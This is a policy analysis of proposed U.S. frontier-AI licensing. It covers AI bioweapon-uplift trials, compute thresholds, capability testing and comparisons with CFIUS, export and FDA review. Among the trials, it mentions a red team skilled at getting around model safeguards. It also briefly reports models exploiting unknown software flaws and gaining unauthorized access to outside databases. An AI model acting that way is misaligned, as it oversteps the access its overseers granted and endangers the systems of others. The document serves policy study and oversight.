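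### RAND's red-team experiment

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 15 teams of three researchers for the final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and asked each team to plan a biological attack on paper. Twelve teams made up the main experiment, with three assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and different language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

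Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores so that a plan had to do well on both to rate highly.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
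| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would often arise by chance even if the models made no difference. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

The comparison is small, with four plans against eight. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models might have made plans 1.2 points worse or 0.8 points better, which would be a considerable improvement on an average of 3.52. Scores also depended heavily on the team. Model A's team scored 1.23 points above the internet-only team in the fourth scenario and 1.20 below it in the third.

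The results from the three extra teams were consistent with this. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15, although both had a model. The third was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards and wrote the highest-scoring plan. But it started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credited its success mainly to the team's careful reading of academic papers.

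Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The experiment therefore tested models together with their safeguards, and the framework's evaluation would also have considered both. A poor result could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that its safeguards worked.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quoted RAND's researchers as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A study with twelve teams cannot establish that, and RAND's report is more guarded. In it, the researchers said that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

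The models also dated from the summer of 2023, and the framework exempted every existing model. If the senators had cited the final results, they would have had less reason to worry about the chatbots of that time. The results would not have affected their prediction about later and larger models, because nobody had tested that prediction.

### Novices with newer models

Two trials published in February 2026 did test newer models, and they gave very different impressions.

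The first took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on difficult biology questions and coding tasks, some with only ordinary internet access and others with language models as well. Average accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 0.277 with a model and 0.051 without one. The assisted novices often came close to human experts or outperformed them.

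The second trial took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

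Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models were also further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

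Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect, or they may have more than doubled the success rate.

The most likely reason for the gap between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on skills that text conveys poorly, such as handling equipment and noticing when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch and often suggested the wrong materials. Over the weeks, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped them.

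The laboratory trial comes closest to the baseline test in the December bill, but it also shows how hard such a comparison is. If 5% of novices succeed unaided, confirming a 1.4-fold increase by the usual statistical standards would require roughly 2,200 people in each group. An easier task would need fewer people but would be less informative about weapons. The researchers finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so their results describe models that were already several months old.

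### What developers and other experts have concluded

Companies have acted on inconclusive evidence. Anthropic applied stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about biology, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. The decision is evidence of how seriously Anthropic took the risk, but not of how much the model would help an attacker. Hong and colleagues counted a 2025 Anthropic study among the few earlier laboratory trials, which had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

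After its 2024 experiment, RAND published a more worried assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). In it, Brent and McKelvey argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. They also called for better benchmarks, built around the steps an attacker would have to complete. The two RAND papers do not directly contradict each other, since one tested models from 2023 and the other considered later ones. But examples chosen to show what a model can explain do not establish how many people could carry out the work.

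The first claim therefore has some support for biology. Models give novices knowledge they would struggle to find, and the best laboratory evidence suggests that the practical benefit is small and could be zero. There is much less evidence for the chemical and nuclear risks in the framework. On cyberattacks, the senators relied largely on warnings from officials and papers about what models might do, rather than on trials of attackers with and without AI.

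### Capable models below 10^26 operations

Like his colleague Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used considerably fewer, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

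According to the thread, the total also includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Biden's order did not make clear whether this later training counted toward the threshold, and the senators adopted the number without settling the question. Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below 10^26 whether or not it counts, so under the framework Anthropic could have released them without a license.

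However, Vladimir Nesov replied in backslashN's thread that Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still be above the framework's threshold. If so, the framework would have covered the models that most needed checking, as intended.

Even then, the framework might not have covered equally capable models for long. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer training methods were three times as efficient. A developer could then match that model with about 10^26 operations, right at the framework's threshold. Both figures are one commenter's guesses, but it is well established that training methods are becoming more efficient. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that training algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a little slower than MIRI's estimate.

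The framework's hardware reports would also have become less useful. A cluster one-tenth the size of the reporting threshold the senators suggested, running at a third of full speed, could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in about 104 days, and the threshold would not require anyone to report the cluster.

IT之家 reported that McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had fallen outside the rules because those rules relied on the compute threshold alone.

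### How many models exceed a threshold, and who counts

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models have passed 10^26 operations, because the leading developers usually keep their totals secret. According to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's totals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

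In their April letter, the senators meant to cover "only the very largest and most advanced models". If Congress had lowered the framework's threshold to 10^25 operations, the oversight entity could have faced dozens of evaluations a year, many more than the letter might lead a reader to expect. Each would have needed specialists in several kinds of weapon.

A legal threshold also needs a method of counting operations, which the senators did not supply. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warned that technical ambiguities create loopholes and proposed seven principles for closing them. One ambiguity is whether to count the operations used to produce another model whose outputs became training data. A company could perform most of the operations in training a model it never releases, then train a smaller one on that model's outputs.

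The number of training operations may also be only weakly related to a model's ability. Training on images and audio can take more operations than training on text, and a model's design can raise or lower the total (JOLT Digest, 2026). Chips can do several times as many operations per second with short, imprecise numbers as with longer ones, but the framework counted every operation equally.

### A lower threshold, or a larger company

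The simplest fix is a lower threshold, such as the 10^25 operations that Anthropic recommends. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. To argue for the proposal, Anthropic also had to disclose figures that its competitors keep private.

In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that a draft bill written by Anthropic, which used the 10^25 threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold could cover more companies over time as computing gets cheaper. Bengio and colleagues estimated that chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, so the price of a fixed amount of computing would fall by about four-fifths in five years. Many more companies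 could then afford a training run that only a few can afford today.

Sacks and McCandlish described opposite errors in the same kind of rule. Cheaper chips bring more small companies over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let more capable models stay under it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told California's advisers on frontier AI that both errors could occur at once, and that updating might be the most important part of an AI policy. The December bill allowed two years between recommendations for changing the threshold. At the rate Bengio and colleagues gave, algorithms would become about six times as efficient in that time.

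California dealt with part of the problem by also taking the developer's size into account. To avoid overburdening startups, a California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million a year to the compute threshold in SB 53's definition of a "large developer". Legislators later raised the amount (California Assembly, 2025).

A revenue test addresses Sacks's worry about startups better than a higher compute threshold would. But revenue indicates only whether a company can afford to comply. The test would exempt a small laboratory with a capable biology model, even though that laboratory's work might most need checking.

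### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of the model's performance. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures.

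Loss has one clear advantage over counting operations. It falls when a company finds a better algorithm, even if the operation count does not rise. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could use that stage to make a model much more useful to a hacker without changing its pretraining loss.

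Testing directly for dangerous abilities avoids this problem, and the working group preferred that approach in the roadmap. Five days after the roadmap appeared, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues published a similar idea in *Science*. They wanted requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Bengio and Russell had both taken part in the eighth forum.

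The same authors explained that such tests are a weak basis for a rule because an evaluation can sometimes prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably prove that it lacks one. The ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. The authors wanted developers to be responsible for showing that a model was safe. They also wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, so one can prefer rules based on capabilities to rules based on compute and still support licensing.

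The result of a capability test also depends on how much computing power the testers use. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solved harder tasks when researchers let them use more computing power during a test, and that the speed of progress at the frontier also appeared to change. The institute had already suggested in March 2026 that modest limits on computing power understated what models could do in cyber tasks. A regulator that set a capability threshold would therefore have to specify how much computing power the test should use, or a developer could stay under the threshold by using very little.

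The two 2026 biology trials raise a further difficulty for the roadmap's approach. A rule based on written virology questions might cover a model that raised novices' scores fivefold, but a rule that required a proven increase in laboratory success would not have covered the mid-2025 models. Choosing between these rules is partly a policy judgment about whether officials should act when a model supplies dangerous knowledge or wait for proof that people can use it.

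The evidence favors the working group's view that what a developer may do with a finished model should depend on the model's capabilities. Operation counts are still useful before training. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommended treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it. The framework came close to this, but a model below its threshold would have faced no evaluation, even if its developer had already found that it could help someone make a weapon.

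## Arguments about licensing, and what existing licensing systems show

Even if a model's capabilities could be measured perfectly, people would still disagree about whether its developer should have to wait for permission to release it. Supporters of licensing argue that some harms are irreversible. Opponents argue that officials would be slow, poorly informed and too close to the largest companies. The federal government already reviews foreign investments, sensitive exports and new drugs, and its record supports parts of both arguments.

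### Why supporters want permission before release

The case for a license is strongest for open-weight models, because users may be able to remove the safeguards, as the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted in 2024. If officials discover a danger after a company publishes the weights, it is too late to block the release.

The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards or shut the service down. A power to prohibit the service at any time while it was running would achieve much of what a license does, but it would come too late to stop any user who had already obtained the crucial instructions.

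Some opponents of licensing, including IBM, would rather let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to spend money on safeguards. But a pandemic could cost more than any company owns, and beyond that point the prospect of larger damages gives a company no further reason to be careful. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model had helped the attacker.

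Supporters add that a license would affect very few firms. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, and the senators behind the framework made the same point when they limited it to the largest models. This argument counts only the direct burden on developers, but every business and scientist hoping to use a new model would also have to wait for it.

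### New entrants and the largest companies

Opponents say that licensing protects established companies from competition. Romney's group anticipated this objection and wrote in its Senate letter that new requirements must not "bar new entrants". It relied on the compute threshold as a safeguard, since a startup would not reach it until it could afford an enormous training run.

The threshold helps small developers but not a startup trying to become a large one. Khan criticized a similar plan from OpenAI for this reason, calling its audits and evaluations "a tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier. The effect on such startups would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for the tests. The framework proposed a threshold but did not say who would pay.

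The delay could hurt a startup more than the cost of licensing. An established company could keep selling its earlier models during the review, while a startup with only one model would have spent its money and have nothing to sell. A firm deadline for reviews would therefore help new entrants more than a slightly higher threshold, but the framework had no deadline.

Critics also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture is more likely with only five or so applicants, because the agency would depend on them for information and expertise. In *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, develop its test methods with the companies. Khan replied that the government could acquire the methods and the staff itself.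 Khan also thought that, with so few laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

Qualified people are scarce, and they move between government, research and industry. Thirteen people wrote *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, with help from advisers. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another has joined a California state office, and one adviser now works at OpenAI. A licensing agency would be hiring from the same small group, though none of these moves shows improper influence.

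Regulatory capture is also a risk without licensing. Khan noted that under OpenAI's plan, each company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to withhold from the public. Licensing makes capture more harmful because a captured agency could keep rivals out of the market. Published criteria and open consultation would reduce that danger, though officials could not publish every detail of a test for weapons knowledge.

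### Weak tests

Licensing depends on reliable evaluations of what a model can do. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment called testing for catastrophically dangerous abilities a very young field. Two years later Khan wrote that the field still had no agreed evaluation methods, even for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Without reliable tests, officials could refuse to license a harmless model or, worse, officially approve a dangerous one.

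The Carnegie Endowment proposed starting with cheap tests that are easier than the dangerous tasks themselves. If a model answers biology questions worse than people do without AI, it is unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons, and officials can clear it quickly. Officials would save slow laboratory trials for models that do well on the first tests, and would act when a model came near a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that it had one.

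This is sensible, but it would clear few of the models the framework was meant to cover. By early 2026, language models had raised novices' scores on virology questions about fivefold, so a new frontier model would probably score well on the easy tests and so need the expensive ones.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) described the resulting dilemma in *Trust but Verify*: acting early could lock in ineffective rules, and waiting could leave the public exposed. They favored California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Their case is a better argument against immediate licensing than the usual complaint that regulation slows innovation, because the disclosures would help officials write better tests. But models had already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside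 databases, according to the same report, so evidence gathered after release can come from real incidents.

### Open weights and the First Amendment

Researchers and small companies value open-weight models because they can study and change them without a large company's consent. The framework addressed this concern with tiers that left room for open release of low-risk models. Evaluators would have to ignore any safeguard that a user could remove, as MIRI had advised, so the most capable models would have the most trouble qualifying as low-risk.

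Licensing also faces a constitutional objection. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argued that restricting open release, or even access through a company's servers, would be an administrative prior restraint. They thought the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the outcome would depend partly on what the government was restricting.

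Courts can uphold an administrative prior restraint if it has the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censor, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. If courts applied that rule to AI models, the framework's lack of deadlines and appeals would be a serious legal weakness. The December bill included deadlines and appeals, though the appeals went to the Secretary of Commerce rather than a judge.

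### Delay and foreign rivals

The remaining objection is that Chinese developers would keep releasing models while American companies waited. The framework would not have delayed training or internal use, so a company could have used its newest model for its own research during the review. But it would have lost revenue and the chance to learn from many users.

Most developers could tolerate waiting a month or two for a license, but a year's wait would be very damaging in a field that moves this fast. The best available evidence on likely waits comes from agencies that already make licensing decisions.

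### The foreign-investment committee

The first of the framework's four options for an oversight body was modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Department chairs. Romney's group did not propose copying CFIUS's rules on who must ask permission, which are much looser than a licensing requirement.

Most foreign buyers can choose whether to file with CFIUS, but filing is mandatory for certain investments in companies that make critical technologies and for some in which a foreign government holds a substantial interest. CFIUS reported handling 207 full notices in 2025 and 140 shorter filings called declarations, 51 of them mandatory.

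A buyer who doesn't have to file with CFIUS can complete a deal without its clearance, but the committee's power to call in the deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) pointed out. Once the committee clears a deal, it will not reopen the case unless, for example, the parties gave it false information or broke an agreement. Many buyers therefore file voluntarily to get this "safe harbor" and be sure of keeping what they bought.

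The committee has 30 days to answer a declaration. For a full notice, it has 45 days for a review, 45 more for an investigation and, in extraordinary cases, another 15. The president then has 15 days to decide any case it refers. In 2025, cases that ended in review averaged 45 days, and those that went to an investigation averaged 83.

Those averages exclude the days when government shutdowns suspended deadlines. Funding lapses suspended the deadlines for 2025 cases for more than 120 days in total. Under the framework's license, a shutdown could have halted every frontier release in the country. Under the December bill, a 43-day shutdown like the one in fall 2025 would have used up almost half of the 90-day review, unless Congress had also suspended that deadline.

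Outright refusals are rare, and the committee more often attaches conditions to a deal. Presidents issued nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, two of them on notices from 2025. In seven other cases from 2025, the parties abandoned the deal because the committee could find no way to remove the risk or because they rejected its terms. Those two decisions and seven abandoned deals made up about 4% of that year's notices. The committee attached conditions in about 12% of cases.

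The committee did not publish a headcount, but it reported "considerable staffing shortages" during the shutdowns. It also has trouble finding deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible unfiled deals, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

### Export licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department runs a true licensing system for exports. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. A company that needs one cannot ship until the bureau grants it.

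The law sets a benchmark of 90 days for processing license applications. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, which presented this as fast and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) called the 2025 average "a stark increase" from 38 days in 2023.

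Both descriptions cover only applications that the bureau has finished, so an application pending for a year does not raise the average until the bureau decides it. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), companies reported applications pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Technology exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also reported longer reviews and less information about the status of their applications. Frustrated companies may be more likely to answer such surveys, but some applications clearly take far longer than the 62-day average.

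The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 85% of nearly 38,000 export license applications in fiscal year 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Its approval rate for sensitive buyers is much lower. In 2021, it decided nearly $560 billion in applications involving Chinese companies on its Entity List, a list of restricted parties, and denied, revoked or returned more than $337 billion of that, about 60% (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

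Licensing policy can also change without a change in the law. The bureau said that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licenses for companies on the list, while the Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. AI licensing could likewise become stricter or looser after an election.

The bureau's staffing has not kept up with its workload. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit Schumer had requested from Congress's watchdog, found that the bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, 52 of them vacant. The licensing division had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, although annual applications had risen 53% by 2023. The bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce.

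GAO's other findings are relevant to the framework's interagency option. The Defense, Energy and State Departments also review export applications, but they could not easily see all the relevant files, some of which were in separate classified systems. Reviewers sometimes recommended a denial just to start a dispute that would give them more information. The Defense Department identified seven licenses from which the bureau had removed agreed conditions without consulting it. Its officials discovered this only while looking up old cases. The bureau said the conditions were redundant or did not apply.

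The framework's tiers would have depended on such conditions. For example, the Energy Department's scientists might have agreed to release a biology model only because its license limited it to vetted laboratories. If the Commerce Department had then dropped that limit as redundant, the scientists might not have found out until unvetted users had the model.

### Drug approval

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objected. The December bill would have treated AI models in a similar way. Since 1962, the FDA has had to approve a new drug before it can be sold.

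The thalidomide case showed the weakness of that rule. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative off the American market by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait for approval. Public safety had depended on one official's persistence in using a procedural gap. The December bill had a similar gap because it set no deadline for accepting a notice.

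At an earlier stage, the FDA still lets a company begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after submitting its plans, unless the agency orders it to hold off. These tests put a limited number of volunteers at risk, under medical supervision, and the company needs approval before it can sell the drug to the public. A similar system for AI would let a developer give a model to a small group of vetted users unless officials objected, but require approval before the developer published the weights.

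Under its agreements with the drug industry, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. When it refuses an application, it usually sends the company a letter listing the faults, which the company can correct before applying again. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 such letters about drugs it had since approved, so counting refusals alone would make the system look harsher than it is.

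Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug reviewing. The advocacy group ControlAI, which wants the government to license frontier developers, recommends the same arrangement for an AI regulator. Fees would let the agency hire staff without relying on Congress every year, but with only five or so companies paying, each could have far more influence than a drug company has over the FDA. Congress could set the fees in law to limit this. Fees did not prevent staff cuts at the FDA. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees, although it said drug reviewers would keep their jobs.

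### What carries over to a few AI developers

| | Foreign investment | Export licenses | New drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must apply | Some investors in critical technology and some with government backing; others may choose | Exporters of controlled items, depending on destination and buyer | Every company selling a new drug |
| If the agency is silent | Most deals can go ahead but stay open to challenge | The company cannot export | The company cannot sell |
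| Time allowed | 30 days for a declaration; 90 to 105 for a notice, plus 15 for the president | 90 days | Goals of six or ten months |
| Average time in 2025 | 45 days in review, 83 with an investigation | 62 days | Not comparable, because the clock can restart after a refusal |
| Refusals | Two by the president in 2025; seven more deals abandoned over security | About 15% not approved in fiscal 2023 | Refused applicants can correct faults and reapply |
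| Staffing | No published headcount | 585 positions in the bureau, 218 in the licensing division | Partly funded by fees; about 3,500 job cuts announced in 2025 |

AI licensing would involve far fewer cases. An agency that received ten models a year could assign a team to each one, so the Commerce Department's difficulty in keeping enough expert staff is a better guide to how it would work than the long queues for export licenses. With so few cases, the agency would also lack precedents, and one illness or resignation could delay a major release.

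The agencies' conditions would work for models on a company's servers. Officials could require the company to check its users, report attempted misuse and admit inspectors, much as CFIUS does under the 234 agreements and conditions it was monitoring at the end of 2025. After a CFIUS review, the president can order a foreign buyer to sell a company it has already bought, and the FDA can take a drug off the market. There is no equivalent remedy for published weights, so the case for a rule that treats an agency's silence as a denial is strongest for open release.

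A drug also stays the same after approval, while developers keep adjusting their models, so an AI agency would have to keep deciding which updates needed a new review.

In 2026 the two leading American developers disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observed that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. Three years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate to require licenses. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release.

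### Models or companies

Romney's group wanted to license the release of each model, whereas ControlAI would license the developer and oversee each model before, during and after its development. A company license would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which would go unevaluated under the framework. It would also still apply if a more efficient training method kept a model under the compute threshold.

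Regulating companies requires deciding which ones to cover. California uses both training compute and revenue. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, drafted a statute that sets the threshold at an average of 25 million monthly American users over the previous twelve months, including users of affiliated companies.

That measure would cover companies with wide public reach but could miss dangerous ones. A developer with no users for six months and 40 million for the next six would average 20 million and stay below the threshold. The draft counts people who use the developer's own system, so those running an open-weight model on their own computers would apparently not count. A laboratory selling a capable biology model to 200 customers would also fall far below the threshold.

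Existing agencies regulate both products and companies. The FDA approves each drug and inspects the factories that make it. CFIUS decides on a deal and then supervises the companies involved, and it made 40 site visits in 2025. OpenAI's blueprint combines an evaluation of each model with a yearly audit of the large developers' internal controls.

Combining company rules with decisions about individual models makes sense for AI too. Protecting weights from theft and overseeing internal use are continuing duties, so they suit company rules. Publishing a model's weights is a single, irreversible act, so a decision about that model is the better check.

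### Firms that matter to the nation

An important company can argue that rules would also weaken the country, and both groups of senators took that concern seriously. Romney's group wrote that American industry must be able to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted the United States to stay "at the forefront of innovation", and named the Chinese Communist Party as a competitor when discussing self-driving vehicles and AI's energy needs.

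The framework placed almost its entire burden on the leading developers. The working group raised the possibility of classifying models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands, and these would be among the country's most valuable models. Neither group concluded that the most important companies should have lighter duties.

If several American laboratories are close together, a two-month delay for one of them does little harm to the national lead, because the others can keep releasing models. The delay would do more harm if one company were far ahead, but a careless release would also be more dangerous, because that company's model would be the most useful to a terrorist and the most attractive to foreign spies.

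The government already treats an American company's importance as a reason for scrutiny when a foreign buyer wants to acquire it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) considers whether the company works in a sensitive field with few alternative suppliers, and it can require the company to keep supplying the government after a sale. Because CFIUS is concerned with foreign control, its reviews don't prove that a domestic company needs a license to release its own product, but they do show that being vital to national security has not usually exempted companies from national security rules.

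The importance of frontier AI is a good reason to make its review faster. In 2025 the Treasury Department began a pilot program that collects information from trusted foreign investors before they propose a deal, so that officials have less to check later. An AI agency could likewise inspect a developer's security and test methods while the model was still in training. It would then need to examine only the finished model after training, which would delay the developer less relative to its foreign rivals.

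## What came of the roadmap's recommendations

Congress has carried out very little of the roadmap in the two and a half years since its release, though that is a short record compared with the decades of decisions by export and drug regulators. Civilian spending on AI research stayed near a tenth of the $32 billion goal, and none of the five bills traced below became law. Congress did act on one request, for legislation against sexual deepfakes.

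### Spending against the $32 billion goal

The goal covered civilian AI, which the official figures do not separate cleanly from defense AI. NITRD labeled its totals "nondefense", including the $2.98 billion for fiscal year 2024. But the agency tables behind that figure, in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), include the Defense Department and its advanced research agency, DARPA. Without them, the 2024 figure is about $2.3 billion.

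The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) revises the council's earlier numbers and gives $3.9 billion for 2024, or $3.1 billion without the military. The newer figure reflects final budgets and probably a broader definition of AI research, so the increase is not evidence of new money. The table below compares the newer figures, again without the military, with the schedule that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed.

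| Fiscal year | Commission's schedule | Civilian AI research | Share of $32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | 10% |
| 2025, estimated | $16 billion | $3.3 billion | 10% |
| 2026, president's request | $32 billion | $2.2 billion | 7% |

The roadmap counted the National Nuclear Security Administration's work as defense, but subtracting that agency as well would lower each figure by less than $0.1 billion.

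Fiscal year 2024 was more than half over when the roadmap came out, so fiscal 2025 was the first year it could have influenced much. Civilian spending rose about 7% that year. At that rate, it would reach $32 billion around 2056.

The president's request for 2026 would have cut the total by about a third, with more than three quarters of the cut falling on the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The council attributed the reductions partly to a search for savings and partly to agencies' tendency to spend more on high-priority research than presidents request. Congress also sets its own amounts, so the final figure for 2026 may well be higher.

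The outlook for 2027 was somewhat better. Government Executive (2026) reported that the president's request largely spared AI from cuts and included $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department. Even if Congress added all of that to the 2025 level, the total would be about $4.5 billion, or 14% of the goal.

Congress never passed the emergency funding that the working group wanted to close the gap. For 2025, the council's tables show $4.9 million in supplemental funding for civilian AI research, all at the Food and Drug Administration. Congress provides supplemental funding outside the regular spending bills.

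The comparison is a little unfair because the council counts only research, and the working group wanted the money to cover other items too. But those items would have had to receive almost $29 billion a year to make up the difference.

The working group's spending goal for AI was also equivalent to a sixth of all federal research and development funding. The Congressional Research Service put that funding, military and civilian, at about $192 billion in 2025.

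### The bills the roadmap named

The four senators expected faster results from legislation. They hoped to enact several "base hits", or single-issue bills, before the end of 2024, according to Stimers, Wooten and colleagues (2024) in *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*. Schumer also convened the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to his statement published by Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

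The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) came closest to passing. It would have written into law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power, data and software for researchers and teachers who could not afford their own. The National Science Foundation was already running a two-year pilot of the resource. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee followed in September, which left it ready for a vote in both chambers, as Axios (2024) reported. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

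Three of the roadmap's four authors, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, joined Cory Booker in reintroducing the bill on April 29, 2026, as *S. 4441* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the Senate sent it back to the Commerce Committee. In June the House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0. Bill numbers start over with each Congress, so anyone who looks up S. 2714 today may find an unrelated bill on children's use of chatbots.

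Four other bills lapsed at the same time:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), from Cantwell and Young, would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. A House bill discussed below has the same aim.
- The AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) would have set up competitions to solve hard problems with AI.
- The Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138) would have authorized the Bureau of Labor Statistics to record how automation affects jobs and to follow the trends over time.
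- The Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) would have made clear that companies could use a federal small-business loan program to pay for software and cloud computing.

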